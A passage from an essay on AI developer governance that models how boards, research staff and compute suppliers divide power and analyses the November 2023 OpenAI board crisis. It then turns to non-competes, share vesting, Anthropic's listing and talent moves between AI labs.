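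Another possible remedy is to give legal control to whoever already has practical power. Rajan and Zingales argued that this would reduce the resources people waste on fighting. It makes sense if the aim is to make the firm as productive as possible, but much less sense if the board's job is to restrain a developer's staff or investors for the public's benefit, because giving the board's votes to the strongest group would remove that restraint.

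### Formal and real authority

Staff can also get their way without threatening to leave, because they know more than the board. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look identical at first. Some would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly, and each spends effort finding out which are good. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because her own guess would probably be worse. He then has real authority even though she could legally overrule him. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

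The drawback of closer oversight is that people make less effort if they expect the boss to overrule them. Suppose a board would get a value of 100 from its own favourite project and an average of 80 from the staff's favourite. If the board is informed 20% of the time, the staff work hard enough to be informed 80% of the time. The board then chooses in 20% of cases, the staff's proposal goes through in 64%, and nothing happens in 16%. The average value to the board is about 71.

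If the board instead studies matters closely enough to be informed half the time, the staff may also be informed only half the time. The board then chooses in 50% of cases and the staff in 25%, and the outcome is worth 70 to the board. The board has more control but is slightly worse off, even before counting the time it spends studying.

The result depends on how much the board and staff agree. If the staff's favourite were worth only 20 to the board, closer oversight would raise the board's average from about 33 to 55. So a board that broadly trusts its researchers may be better off leaving them alone, while one that fears they will release unsafe models has good reason to investigate.

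Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates gain real authority if the boss has too many matters to follow or must decide quickly. Directors who get a long technical report shortly before a planned release face both problems. Subordinates whose aims differ greatly from the boss's may tell her less if she can overrule them. A board that relies on staff for information may therefore learn less as their disagreement grows.

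Directors who lack information can hire their own experts or allow more time, but neither helps much against a threat to resign. The basic Aghion-Tirole model leaves resignations out, so an informed boss always gets her way. A real board might understand an AI model's risks and still be unable to stop its release if most of the people needed to run the company would resign in protest.

Real authority is also hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but they noted that subordinates stop proposing things they expect the boss to reject. Bosses may likewise avoid decisions they expect their subordinates to resist. Zingales noted that IBM's sales staff had great influence at the top and for a long time kept the company from selling personal computers by mail order, without needing to walk out.

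### Dividing 100 among a company, a team and a compute owner

Unlike an advertising agency's staff, an AI developer's staff cannot do much without a third party's machines. A small example has three parties: F, the legal company, which owns the code, the weights and the customer contracts; R, the research team; and C, the only owner of enough compute.

Together, the company, the team and the compute owner create a value of 100. If the team leaves and works with the compute owner, the two create 80, because they have to rebuild the code and find new customers. If the company keeps the compute but loses the team, it can still sell its existing models for a while, which is worth 20. The company and the team can create nothing without compute, and none of the three can create anything alone.

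The Shapley value is one way to divide the 100. It gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the three could join. For example, if the company joins first, the compute owner second and the team last, the company adds nothing, the compute owner adds 20 and the team adds 80. Hart and Moore used the same rule to divide the gains in their yacht example.

| Order of joining | Company adds | Team adds | Compute owner adds |
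|---|---|---|---|
| F, R, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| F, C, R | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| R, F, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| R, C, F | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| C, F, R | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| C, R, F | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The company owns the weights, the code and the customer contracts, yet it gets only 10. The others can make 80 without it, so it never adds more than 20. The compute owner gets the most because nobody can make anything without compute.

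Now suppose the researchers cannot leave together, so the team and the compute owner make nothing without the company. The company then adds 100 when it joins last, and its share rises to about 36.7. The team's share falls to about 26.7, and the compute owner's share falls to about 36.7 because it can no longer work with the team directly. A sole compute supplier therefore has a financial interest in researchers being free to move.

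In a third version, the researchers can again leave together, but many suppliers compete to sell compute at cost. The compute owner therefore has no bargaining power and gets no share beyond its costs. If the values are measured after paying for compute, the company can make 20 alone and the team can make 80 alone, so they get exactly those amounts.

| Situation | Company | Team | Compute owner |
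|---|---|---|---|
| Team can leave together, one compute owner | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Team cannot leave together, one compute owner | 36.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| Team can leave together, compute sold at cost | 20 | 80 | Its costs only |

The third case is close to Saatchi & Saatchi, where the staff could easily buy nearly everything they needed. Scarce compute halves both the team's share, from 80 to 40, and the company's, so both gain if more suppliers enter the market, even if they disagree about everything else.

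A company could end its dependence on its compute supplier by buying the supplier, but it would still depend on its staff as much as before. In the first version, the combined company would get 60, the sum of the two separate shares, and the team would still get 40.

The numbers are invented, and the shares depend on them. If the existing models were worth 60 without the team instead of 20, the company would be in a much stronger position. The example also measures shares of money, not votes. A company's board might keep every vote while the company gets only 10 of the 100. But people can trade money for influence over decisions. A team that could demand 40 might accept 35 in return for a say over which models the company releases.

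### How a team manages to leave together

The example's least realistic assumption is that the research team acts as one player. Each researcher decides for herself, and one who resigns alone cannot take 80 with her.

Suppose each researcher gets a payoff of 10 from staying and 5 from leaving if most of her colleagues stay. If most of them leave, she gets 6 from staying and 15 from leaving. With these payoffs, she should leave only if she thinks there is more than about a 36% chance that most of the others will leave. If everyone expects the others to stay, everyone stays, even though they would all be better off leaving together.

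A leader can change those expectations. If the researchers all know whom they would follow, each has more reason to expect the others to follow too. Rajan and Zingales made a similar point about businesses that become more valuable as they grow, where people's belief that a firm will lead can be enough to make it lead. They added that this makes such a firm fragile, since one mistake can give its competitors an opening.

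Leaving is less risky when another company with enough compute promises a job to anyone who comes, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in November 2023. If that job is worth 10, a researcher who leaves almost alone gets 10 instead of 5. She then loses nothing by going, so even a small chance that most of the others will go makes leaving the better choice. The company has to make the offer to everyone, because an offer to a few stars would leave the rest facing the original risk.

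Without a deadline, each researcher would still prefer to wait to see what the others do, and if they all wait, nobody leaves. A deadline turns waiting into a decision to stay. It also gives the company less time to make people better offers one by one.

Researchers may never have to leave to get their way, because directors who believe that most of the team would quit have a strong reason to concede first.

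## How OpenAI's board lost to its staff in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom most of the staff wanted to keep. By the following Tuesday night, the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him were leaving the board.

Outsiders know a lot about those five days because private messages and sworn testimony became public when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued Altman and the company, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so it never decided whose account was right (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Messages from the time are better evidence than testimony given years later, especially as some witnesses had a lot of money at stake. One of them, former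 chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, still held about $7 billion of OpenAI's shares, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

### What the board could legally do

A nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit arm, which had raised money from Microsoft ($13 billion) and other investors. These investors had no seats on the nonprofit's board and could not vote its directors out (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

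Microsoft's investment gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions" at OpenAI, such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents. The formal rights GeekWire described did not include choosing the chief executive.

Hardly anyone has disputed that the board could dismiss Altman. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

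### Why the directors acted

Sutskever, who was also a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he thought this was not feasible until several directors had left and the board's majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He then sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. Those directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

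Toner and McCauley already had their own doubts. Both testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. Toner concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

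WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This means the board was not trying to stop a particular model. Safety was still relevant, because directors cannot oversee it if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them.

### The dismissal

On Thursday evening the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they told Altman he was fired and published a statement. *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023) said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision about ten to fifteen minutes before Altman did.

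If the board later had to bargain with Altman, its alternative to a deal was to run OpenAI without him, and at noon on Friday that looked tolerable. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. In its first public statement, which O'Brien (2023) quoted, Microsoft said it remained committed to Murati and her team.

The directors had removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as OpenAI's president. He quit within hours, and so did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

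Those employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The Information reported that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt, and that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected it to happen, or expected a lower price. Staff could therefore expect to make less money by staying at OpenAI under a new chief executive, but they did not yet have a better place to go.

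### Two attempts to find an alternative

Microsoft's lawyers spent Saturday setting up a new subsidiary for Altman to run. By that evening the papers were ready to file, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sent Altman the plan. To start a company on his own, Altman would have had to find money and computers. He could now expect both from Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing and held a licence to its technology. Sutskever, who avoided the internet for most of the weekend, testified that he did not know about the plan at first.

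The board was looking for an alternative too. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not name. Toner publicly disputed his recollection, according to The New Guard's *Closing arguments*, a less established source than the others here.

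A merger could have given the board the new leaders and second research team it lacked. But mergers needed Microsoft's approval, so the directors probably could not have completed one against its wishes.

On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return, with Murati's support. The board turned him down and replaced Murati as chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear had not campaigned for Altman, but the board had lost the executive who knew the company best.

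That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who joined them. This gave every employee a better alternative to staying at OpenAI. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including replacing their unvested shares. That is about $32 million for each of some 770 employees, and less than a third of OpenAI's paper valuation. The staff may not have known the figure when they decided what to do next.

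### The letter and the settlement

On Monday the staff sent the board a letter saying that the signatories might join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* quotes the letter as saying they would do so "imminently" unless the directors appointed new independent ones and all resigned. The signatories also wanted Altman and Brockman back.

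By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to Financial Times reporting carried in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had apologised for his part in the dismissal. The board kept all its legal power after he changed sides because the other three directors could still outvote him.

The board's practical position was much worse. Rivals were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, its customers were contacting Anthropic and another developer, Cohere, and investors were considering a lawsuit. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that even Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence against Altman. If the directors held out, OpenAI might still own its models but have few people left to run the company.

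Sutskever recalled the executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, a director, answered in effect that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

Toner's answer makes sense for a board whose duty is to humanity. Such a board might prefer no company to a dangerous one, so a threat to wreck the company would have little force against it. But after Sunday night, if OpenAI had collapsed, most of its staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority.

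The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and the new board consisted of the technology executive Bret Taylor as chairman, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman told the staff that the company had not lost a single employee (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

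The old directors won concessions for agreeing to reinstate Altman. The staff had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman accepted an investigation and did not get his board seat back until March 2024. The directors could bargain because only they could appoint their successors, and neither the staff nor the investors had a vote.

### How believable the threat to leave was

The simplest explanation for the board's defeat is that the staff could leave together. The timing supports this, since the directors refused to reinstate Altman on Sunday but agreed the day after nearly everyone signed the letter. Murati later testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

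Nobody found out how many employees would have resigned. The Irish Times reported on Tuesday that the board had been prepared to test this. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and refusing to sign becomes awkward once most of one's colleagues have signed. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign".

The staff also had a good reason to hope they would never have to carry out their threat. If Altman came back, they could keep their shares and probably sell some of them. After his return, The Information reported that the share sale was back on track, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock, although Gulf News later noted that the crisis had delayed it. So most of the staff probably preferred Altman's return to a job at Microsoft. Their threat was still credible as long as enough of them would rather work for Altman at Microsoft than stay at OpenAI if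 the board refused.

The directors could find the threat too dangerous to test even if they doubted that all 747 signatories would leave. If half had left, OpenAI would have lost nearly half its staff in a few days, while rivals were improving their models every few months.

### What Microsoft contributed

Another explanation is that Microsoft decided the outcome, because it supplied the computers and already had rights to the technology. Confino called the possibility of Microsoft withholding compute an even bigger trump card than the investors' money. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that Nadella had described Microsoft as being "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying.

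The order of events suggests that Microsoft did not play the leading part. It learned of Altman's dismissal at the last minute and promised to work with Murati. Staff were already threatening to resign when Microsoft made its public offer. If staff had accepted Murati as their new chief executive, Microsoft would probably have kept its promise to her.

Nadella also feared that the staff would go to competitors. He said in his deposition that this would have been the worst outcome, although hiring them was not his preferred solution. He testified, according to Courthouse News, that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or working for Google or Musk. Microsoft had given up scarce computing capacity to support OpenAI and had taken on what Nadella, in testimony covered by GeekWire, called a "massive dependency". Its licence would be worth less if the people who improved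 the technology moved to Google.

In the messages and testimony described here, Microsoft never threatens to switch off OpenAI's computers. A supplier may influence a customer without making a threat, because the customer knows what the supplier could do. But Nadella said publicly on Monday that he would keep working with OpenAI whatever happened.

Microsoft's offer, which the staff cited in their letter, made it much easier for them to act together. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, also offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. But a researcher who went to Salesforce would have had to start again with different code and machines, probably without most of her colleagues. Microsoft could offer the whole team jobs, a leader they knew, enough compute and the technology they had built.

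Microsoft also had some say in the settlement. On Tuesday Altman asked its executives about possible directors. Nadella rejected Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, and testified that he did so because of their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. Neither joined the board. Summers did, although Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky". Nadella said that the board could have ignored his views. Perhaps it could have, but it needed Altman's agreement, and Altman was asking Microsoft whether it would accept the result.

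### Could the board have won by explaining itself?

The directors might still have won if they had explained the dismissal properly. In their letter, the staff complained that the board had given no written evidence despite many requests, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Nadella said he never got a specific reason either. McCauley testified that the directors, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup".

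The directors had 52 pages of accusations they could have used. WilmerHale found that the board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the main people affected or giving Altman a chance to answer. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Murati is the best witness for this explanation. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and she testified that Altman said opposite things to different people and created chaos (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She still wanted him back because, she said, the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

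But her case also suggests that publishing the accusations might not have been enough, since she already knew many of them. The memo was also based largely on what Murati had told Sutskever, who had not spoken to several of the other people it named. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, and Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through one. Altman's supporters would have found such gaps quickly, and Murati would have become the obvious source of the leak.

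Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. If he was right, a careful inquiry announced well in advance might have ended before the board could vote. The directors acted quickly and secretly partly because they already doubted that their legal power would be enough.

Without warning Altman much earlier, the board could still have questioned a few more witnesses, made sure that Murati would stand by the decision, and prepared an explanation for the staff. This might have kept a few hundred people from signing the employees' letter. The board needed to win over only enough researchers and managers to keep OpenAI working while it looked for a new chief executive, not a majority of the staff. The revolt met almost no organised opposition, so it is impossible to tell from it whether the board could have won over enough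 of them.

The threat to leave together is the best supported of the three explanations. Microsoft's offer made that threat more believable, and the board's silence probably led more people to join in.

### How far one case can take the argument

OpenAI's directors lawfully dismissed the company's chief executive, but the response led to a reversal of their decision. The case shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive does not always give a board control over who runs the company.

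We cannot infer from this one case how often boards lose such fights. OpenAI had a popular chief executive, a share sale about to close, a supplier ready to employ everyone and a board that would not explain itself. Because all four were present at once, nobody can tell how many of them the staff needed to win. We also hear much less about boards that replace a chief executive without trouble, or that decide not to try.

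The case also did not test whether a board can stop its staff from releasing a dangerous model. Researchers who agree about a leader may disagree about a safety decision, and some might side with the directors. WilmerHale found that product safety did not cause the dismissal, which makes it harder to draw any conclusion about that kind of dispute. However, OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review. Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board in the settlement with Altman, made up the committee that oversaw the review.

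The staff's victory did not give them lasting control over OpenAI either. By May 2024 their unity looked like a distant memory, according to *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024). Rosie Campbell testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. OpenAI offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left.

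## What keeps researchers at a company and what lets them leave

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had promised them all jobs and California law would not have stopped them from accepting. Researchers who work outside California, or who have more to lose by leaving, may be less free. But most restraints on researchers only make leaving slower or more expensive, and few forbid it.

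### Non-compete clauses and notice periods

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872. Since 2024, employees have been able to sue an employer that tries to enforce one, even if they signed it in another state. California courts have also struck down many clauses that stop people from recruiting their former colleagues, so a team can reassemble elsewhere one member at a time. The main exception to the rule against non-competes is that someone who buys a business can still enforce one against the seller.

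Employers can't legally keep researchers by agreeing not to hire each other's staff. The US Justice Department made Google, Apple and several other companies end such agreements in 2010, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

Most other American states enforce a non-compete if its length and scope are reasonable. Florida went further in 2025 and let employers bind some well-paid staff for up to four years. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes in 2024, but a court in Texas threw out the rule and the agency later dropped its appeal.

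Non-competes reduce movement, though perhaps less than one might expect. Michigan made them enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming estimated that the change made inventors there change jobs about 8% less often. The effect was larger for specialists in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers are.

British courts also enforce reasonable non-competes, which matters because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Press reports in 2025 described DeepMind clauses that lasted six months for some engineers and a year for some senior researchers, whom Google kept paying. A British employer can also hold senior staff to a notice period, often three months, and pay them to stay at home during it, whereas most American employees can leave the same day. If a British team breaks its contracts by planning its departure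 together, a court may delay the move long enough to cancel the head start the team gained by doing so.

None of these clauses makes anyone keep working. But a year away is a long time when leading models stay ahead for only a few months, so the clauses probably protect a company's secrets better than they keep its researchers.

### Trade secrets

American law lets departing researchers take their general skills to a new job but not their old employer's trade secrets, such as unpublished code or training methods. Memorised information can still be a trade secret, although it is much harder to prove that someone used it than that they copied a file.

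Elon Musk's xAI tested how much trade secret law helps a company whose staff leave for a rival. It sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, accusing him of taking confidential files. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached xAI's staff and encouraged them to steal secrets, including source code.

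Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI twice. In February, she found that xAI had pointed to eight former employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI had also alleged no facts showing that these people used stolen secrets in their new jobs (Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026)). Lin let xAI revise its complaint, but she dismissed the new version in June and did not allow another revision. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

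Sarah Tishler, a litigator whose comments the law firm Beck Reed Riden republished, said that a company suing a rival must show that the rival received its trade secrets and used them. She said downloaded files and aggressive recruiting are not enough on their own. Trade-secret law can therefore seriously threaten a researcher who copies files, but it does little to stop a rival from hiring researchers who take nothing with them.

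### Unvested shares

Developers pay researchers partly in shares or options that vest, meaning researchers earn them in instalments by staying, typically over four years. Someone who leaves early keeps the vested part and loses the rest.

Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest equally over four years, and their price triples during her first year. If she leaves at the end of that year, she loses unvested shares worth $9 million, and a rival may have to offer her about that much to replace them. If the price instead falls to a third of its original level, she loses only $1 million. Unvested shares are therefore least useful for keeping researchers when the company is in trouble, which may be when it most needs them to stay.

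Companies also compete over how quickly shares vest. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI responded to recruiters by giving out more stock than its competitors, speeding up vesting for new employees and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Faster vesting makes a job offer more attractive, but the new employee soon has less to lose by leaving.

In a private company, even vested shares may be hard to sell. Staff who leave often have about 90 days to exercise their options by buying the shares, and they may owe tax on a gain they can't collect yet. The company usually decides who may sell and when. OpenAI let more than 600 current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's newly rich staff. That is about $11 million each on average. Because former employees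 could take part, resigning did not always mean losing the chance to sell.

### What a stock market listing changes

A listing gives staff a regular way to sell their vested shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported from the company's filings that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offering price of $83, these were worth about $235 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the average holding at over $40 million, though an estimate Cameron cited implies that nearly half of the 5,300 employees held less than $10 million.

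Anthropic staff could not sell all their shares at once. Huxiu reported that eligible staff could sell at most 10% on the first day, and that most ordinary employees had to set up a trading plan in advance and wait 60 days for it to take effect. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, officers, and current and former staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Shares held by staff and others then become available in stages, with about 1.6 billion free to trade by early February 2027.

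A lock-up of this kind delays a sale, but it gives nobody a reason to stay, because it applies to former employees too. Only unvested shares do that, since an engineer whose shares have all vested can resign in December and sell them in February.

A researcher who has sold her shares depends less on her salary. She can retire, start a company, take a poorly paid job or risk an argument with her boss. Rivals may also find her harder to tempt, because another $10 million means less to someone who already has $40 million. Anthropic's staff also have a separate class of stock that lets them vote on a few matters, but it carries no financial rights, so it gives them no financial reason to stay.

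New grants can restore part of the hold on employees that a company loses when it lists. But a grant made at $83 has less room to grow than options with an exercise price of $2.91, and its holder can watch its value change every day. Huxiu noted that Anthropic's shares fell below the offering price within three trading days. After such a fall, an early employee would still have a large gain, but a new one might have lost money on paper.

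Evidence from earlier listings suggests that some inventors leave after their company goes public. Shai Bernstein, a finance economist, compared American companies that went public between 1985 and 2003 with others that filed to list but withdrew. Stock market swings had pushed some companies to withdraw, which helped him separate the effect of listing from other differences between the two groups. Inventors at the companies that listed were more likely to leave, and those who stayed went on to produce patents that were cited less often. The listed companies also attracted new inventors. None of the companies had staff as rich as Anthropic's, and Anthropic's own listing is too recent to show any effect.

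A stock market listing can make it easier for one person to resign, but it may also make it much more expensive for a rival to hire the whole staff. If even a quarter of the $235 billion in share awards to Anthropic's staff had not vested, a company that hired everyone and replaced those shares would have to pay almost $60 billion, more than twice Microsoft's 2023 estimate of the cost of hiring OpenAI's whole staff.

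### Purpose, colleagues and compute

Some researchers would turn down more money because they believe in their employer's work. Fore, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic tries to find such people by asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question may screen out a few people, but candidates can easily guess the answer the company wants. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described tension after the listing between staff who came for the mission and those attracted by the prospect of shares.

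Belief in the mission can also lead researchers to leave. Several resigned from OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting safety, and money alone would not have kept them. Loyalty to colleagues doesn't reliably keep researchers at a company either, since colleagues who want to stay together may leave together.

The need for compute probably restricts researchers' choices more than any clause in their contracts. Anyone who wants to train the largest models must either work for one of a few companies or raise billions of dollars. This makes it difficult to leave the leading companies altogether but fairly easy to move between them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the researchers he was recruiting wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible.

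### How often researchers move

The most widely quoted figures on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that studies career histories. *#2 AI Labs*, a summary of its 2025 findings, says that 80% of the people who joined Anthropic were still there two years later. The figure was 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic loses about 11% of them a year and OpenAI about 18%.

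The same study found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. These ratios may exaggerate Anthropic's appeal. If they compare numbers of people, part of the difference is due to OpenAI and DeepMind having more engineers who could leave. Anthropic had hired few people by early 2023, so its retention figure rests on a small group. All the figures predate Meta's hiring campaign, which began in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic's listing.

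Zeki Data, a British company that tracks engineers' careers, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining talent in August 2026 while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were losing it (Fortune, 2026).

Lists of individual moves are more detailed but less representative. Keenable's *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers*, a page compiled by machine from public reports, covers moves between eleven AI companies from January 2025 to August 2026. It started with 66 possible moves and kept 46 after removing duplicates and errors. Other pages from the same publisher, covering almost the same period, counted 21 and 14. Journalists also report a famous scientist's departure much more often than an ordinary engineer's. These lists can show where well-known researchers went, but not what share of researchers leave.

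### Meta's hiring campaign

After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, Meta spent heavily to recruit AI researchers. It paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Zuckerberg contacted many researchers himself. Press reports described a few offers as high as $300 million over four years, though most were far smaller.

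Many researchers accepted Meta's offers. Keenable's *The AI talent war* counts 13 who joined in June 2025, including eight from OpenAI in a single wave of announcements. But Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* lists three people who moved from Meta to OpenAI in August. A large offer can persuade a researcher to join without giving her much reason to stay, especially if her former employer will take her back.

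Meta also approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. All of them reportedly refused at first, though some offers exceeded $200 million. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in October. Three others returned to OpenAI together in January 2026, and by August all three had moved again. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* counts six researchers who left Thinking Machines for four different laboratories. Loyalty to a small company with good prospects kept researchers from accepting very large offers for a few months, but not much longer.

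Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It was much more competitive than Llama 4, so the hiring campaign gave Meta a team that could build a strong model quickly. But Meta was also spending heavily on compute, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new researchers.

OpenAI lost some important people to Meta but kept operating and kept its leaders. Unlike Microsoft in 2023, Meta made offers only to selected individuals, so the rest of the staff could not follow them.

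### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a start-up's most important people and pays to license its technology, but does not buy the start-up. The best-known early deal was in March 2024, between Microsoft and Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi. Microsoft reportedly paid about $620 million for a licence that let Inflection keep using and selling the technology, and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Most of the roughly 70 staff moved to Microsoft.

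| Start-up and hirer | Date | Reported payment | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Two founders and most staff | The models and chatbot, under a new chief executive |
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | $330 million | The chief executive and much of the team | A small company selling AI agents |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 researchers | The chatbot service and about 100 staff |
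| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | The coding product, its customers and over 200 staff |
| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder and most staff | A cloud computing business |
| Hume AI, Google | January 2026 | Undisclosed | The chief executive and about seven engineers | The company and its voice products |

A company in California can hire another company's staff without paying their employer, but paying for a licence protects the hirer if the new staff reuse code or methods from their old job. Founders who are also directors could face a lawsuit from their investors if they just left, and the payment gives those investors a reason to agree. This arrangement can also be faster than a large merger, because the companies can often avoid the waiting period that American law requires before one.

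The price of a company can be split between its key people and everything else, as happened with Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. OpenAI had planned to buy all of Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through. Google then agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for a licence and for Windsurf's leaders and top researchers. Three days later the start-up Cognition agreed to buy what was left, including the code, the brand, the customers and most of the staff. Cognition reportedly paid about $250 million, roughly a tenth of what Google paid.

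This ratio probably overstates the value of the people, because Google's payment covered a licence and future pay, and the remaining company had just lost its leaders and needed a buyer quickly. But it is close to what the theory of ownership would predict if a few people were the critical resource. Cognition acquired legal title to nearly everything Windsurf owned, but most of the money went to the people who had left and to the investors whose agreement Google needed.

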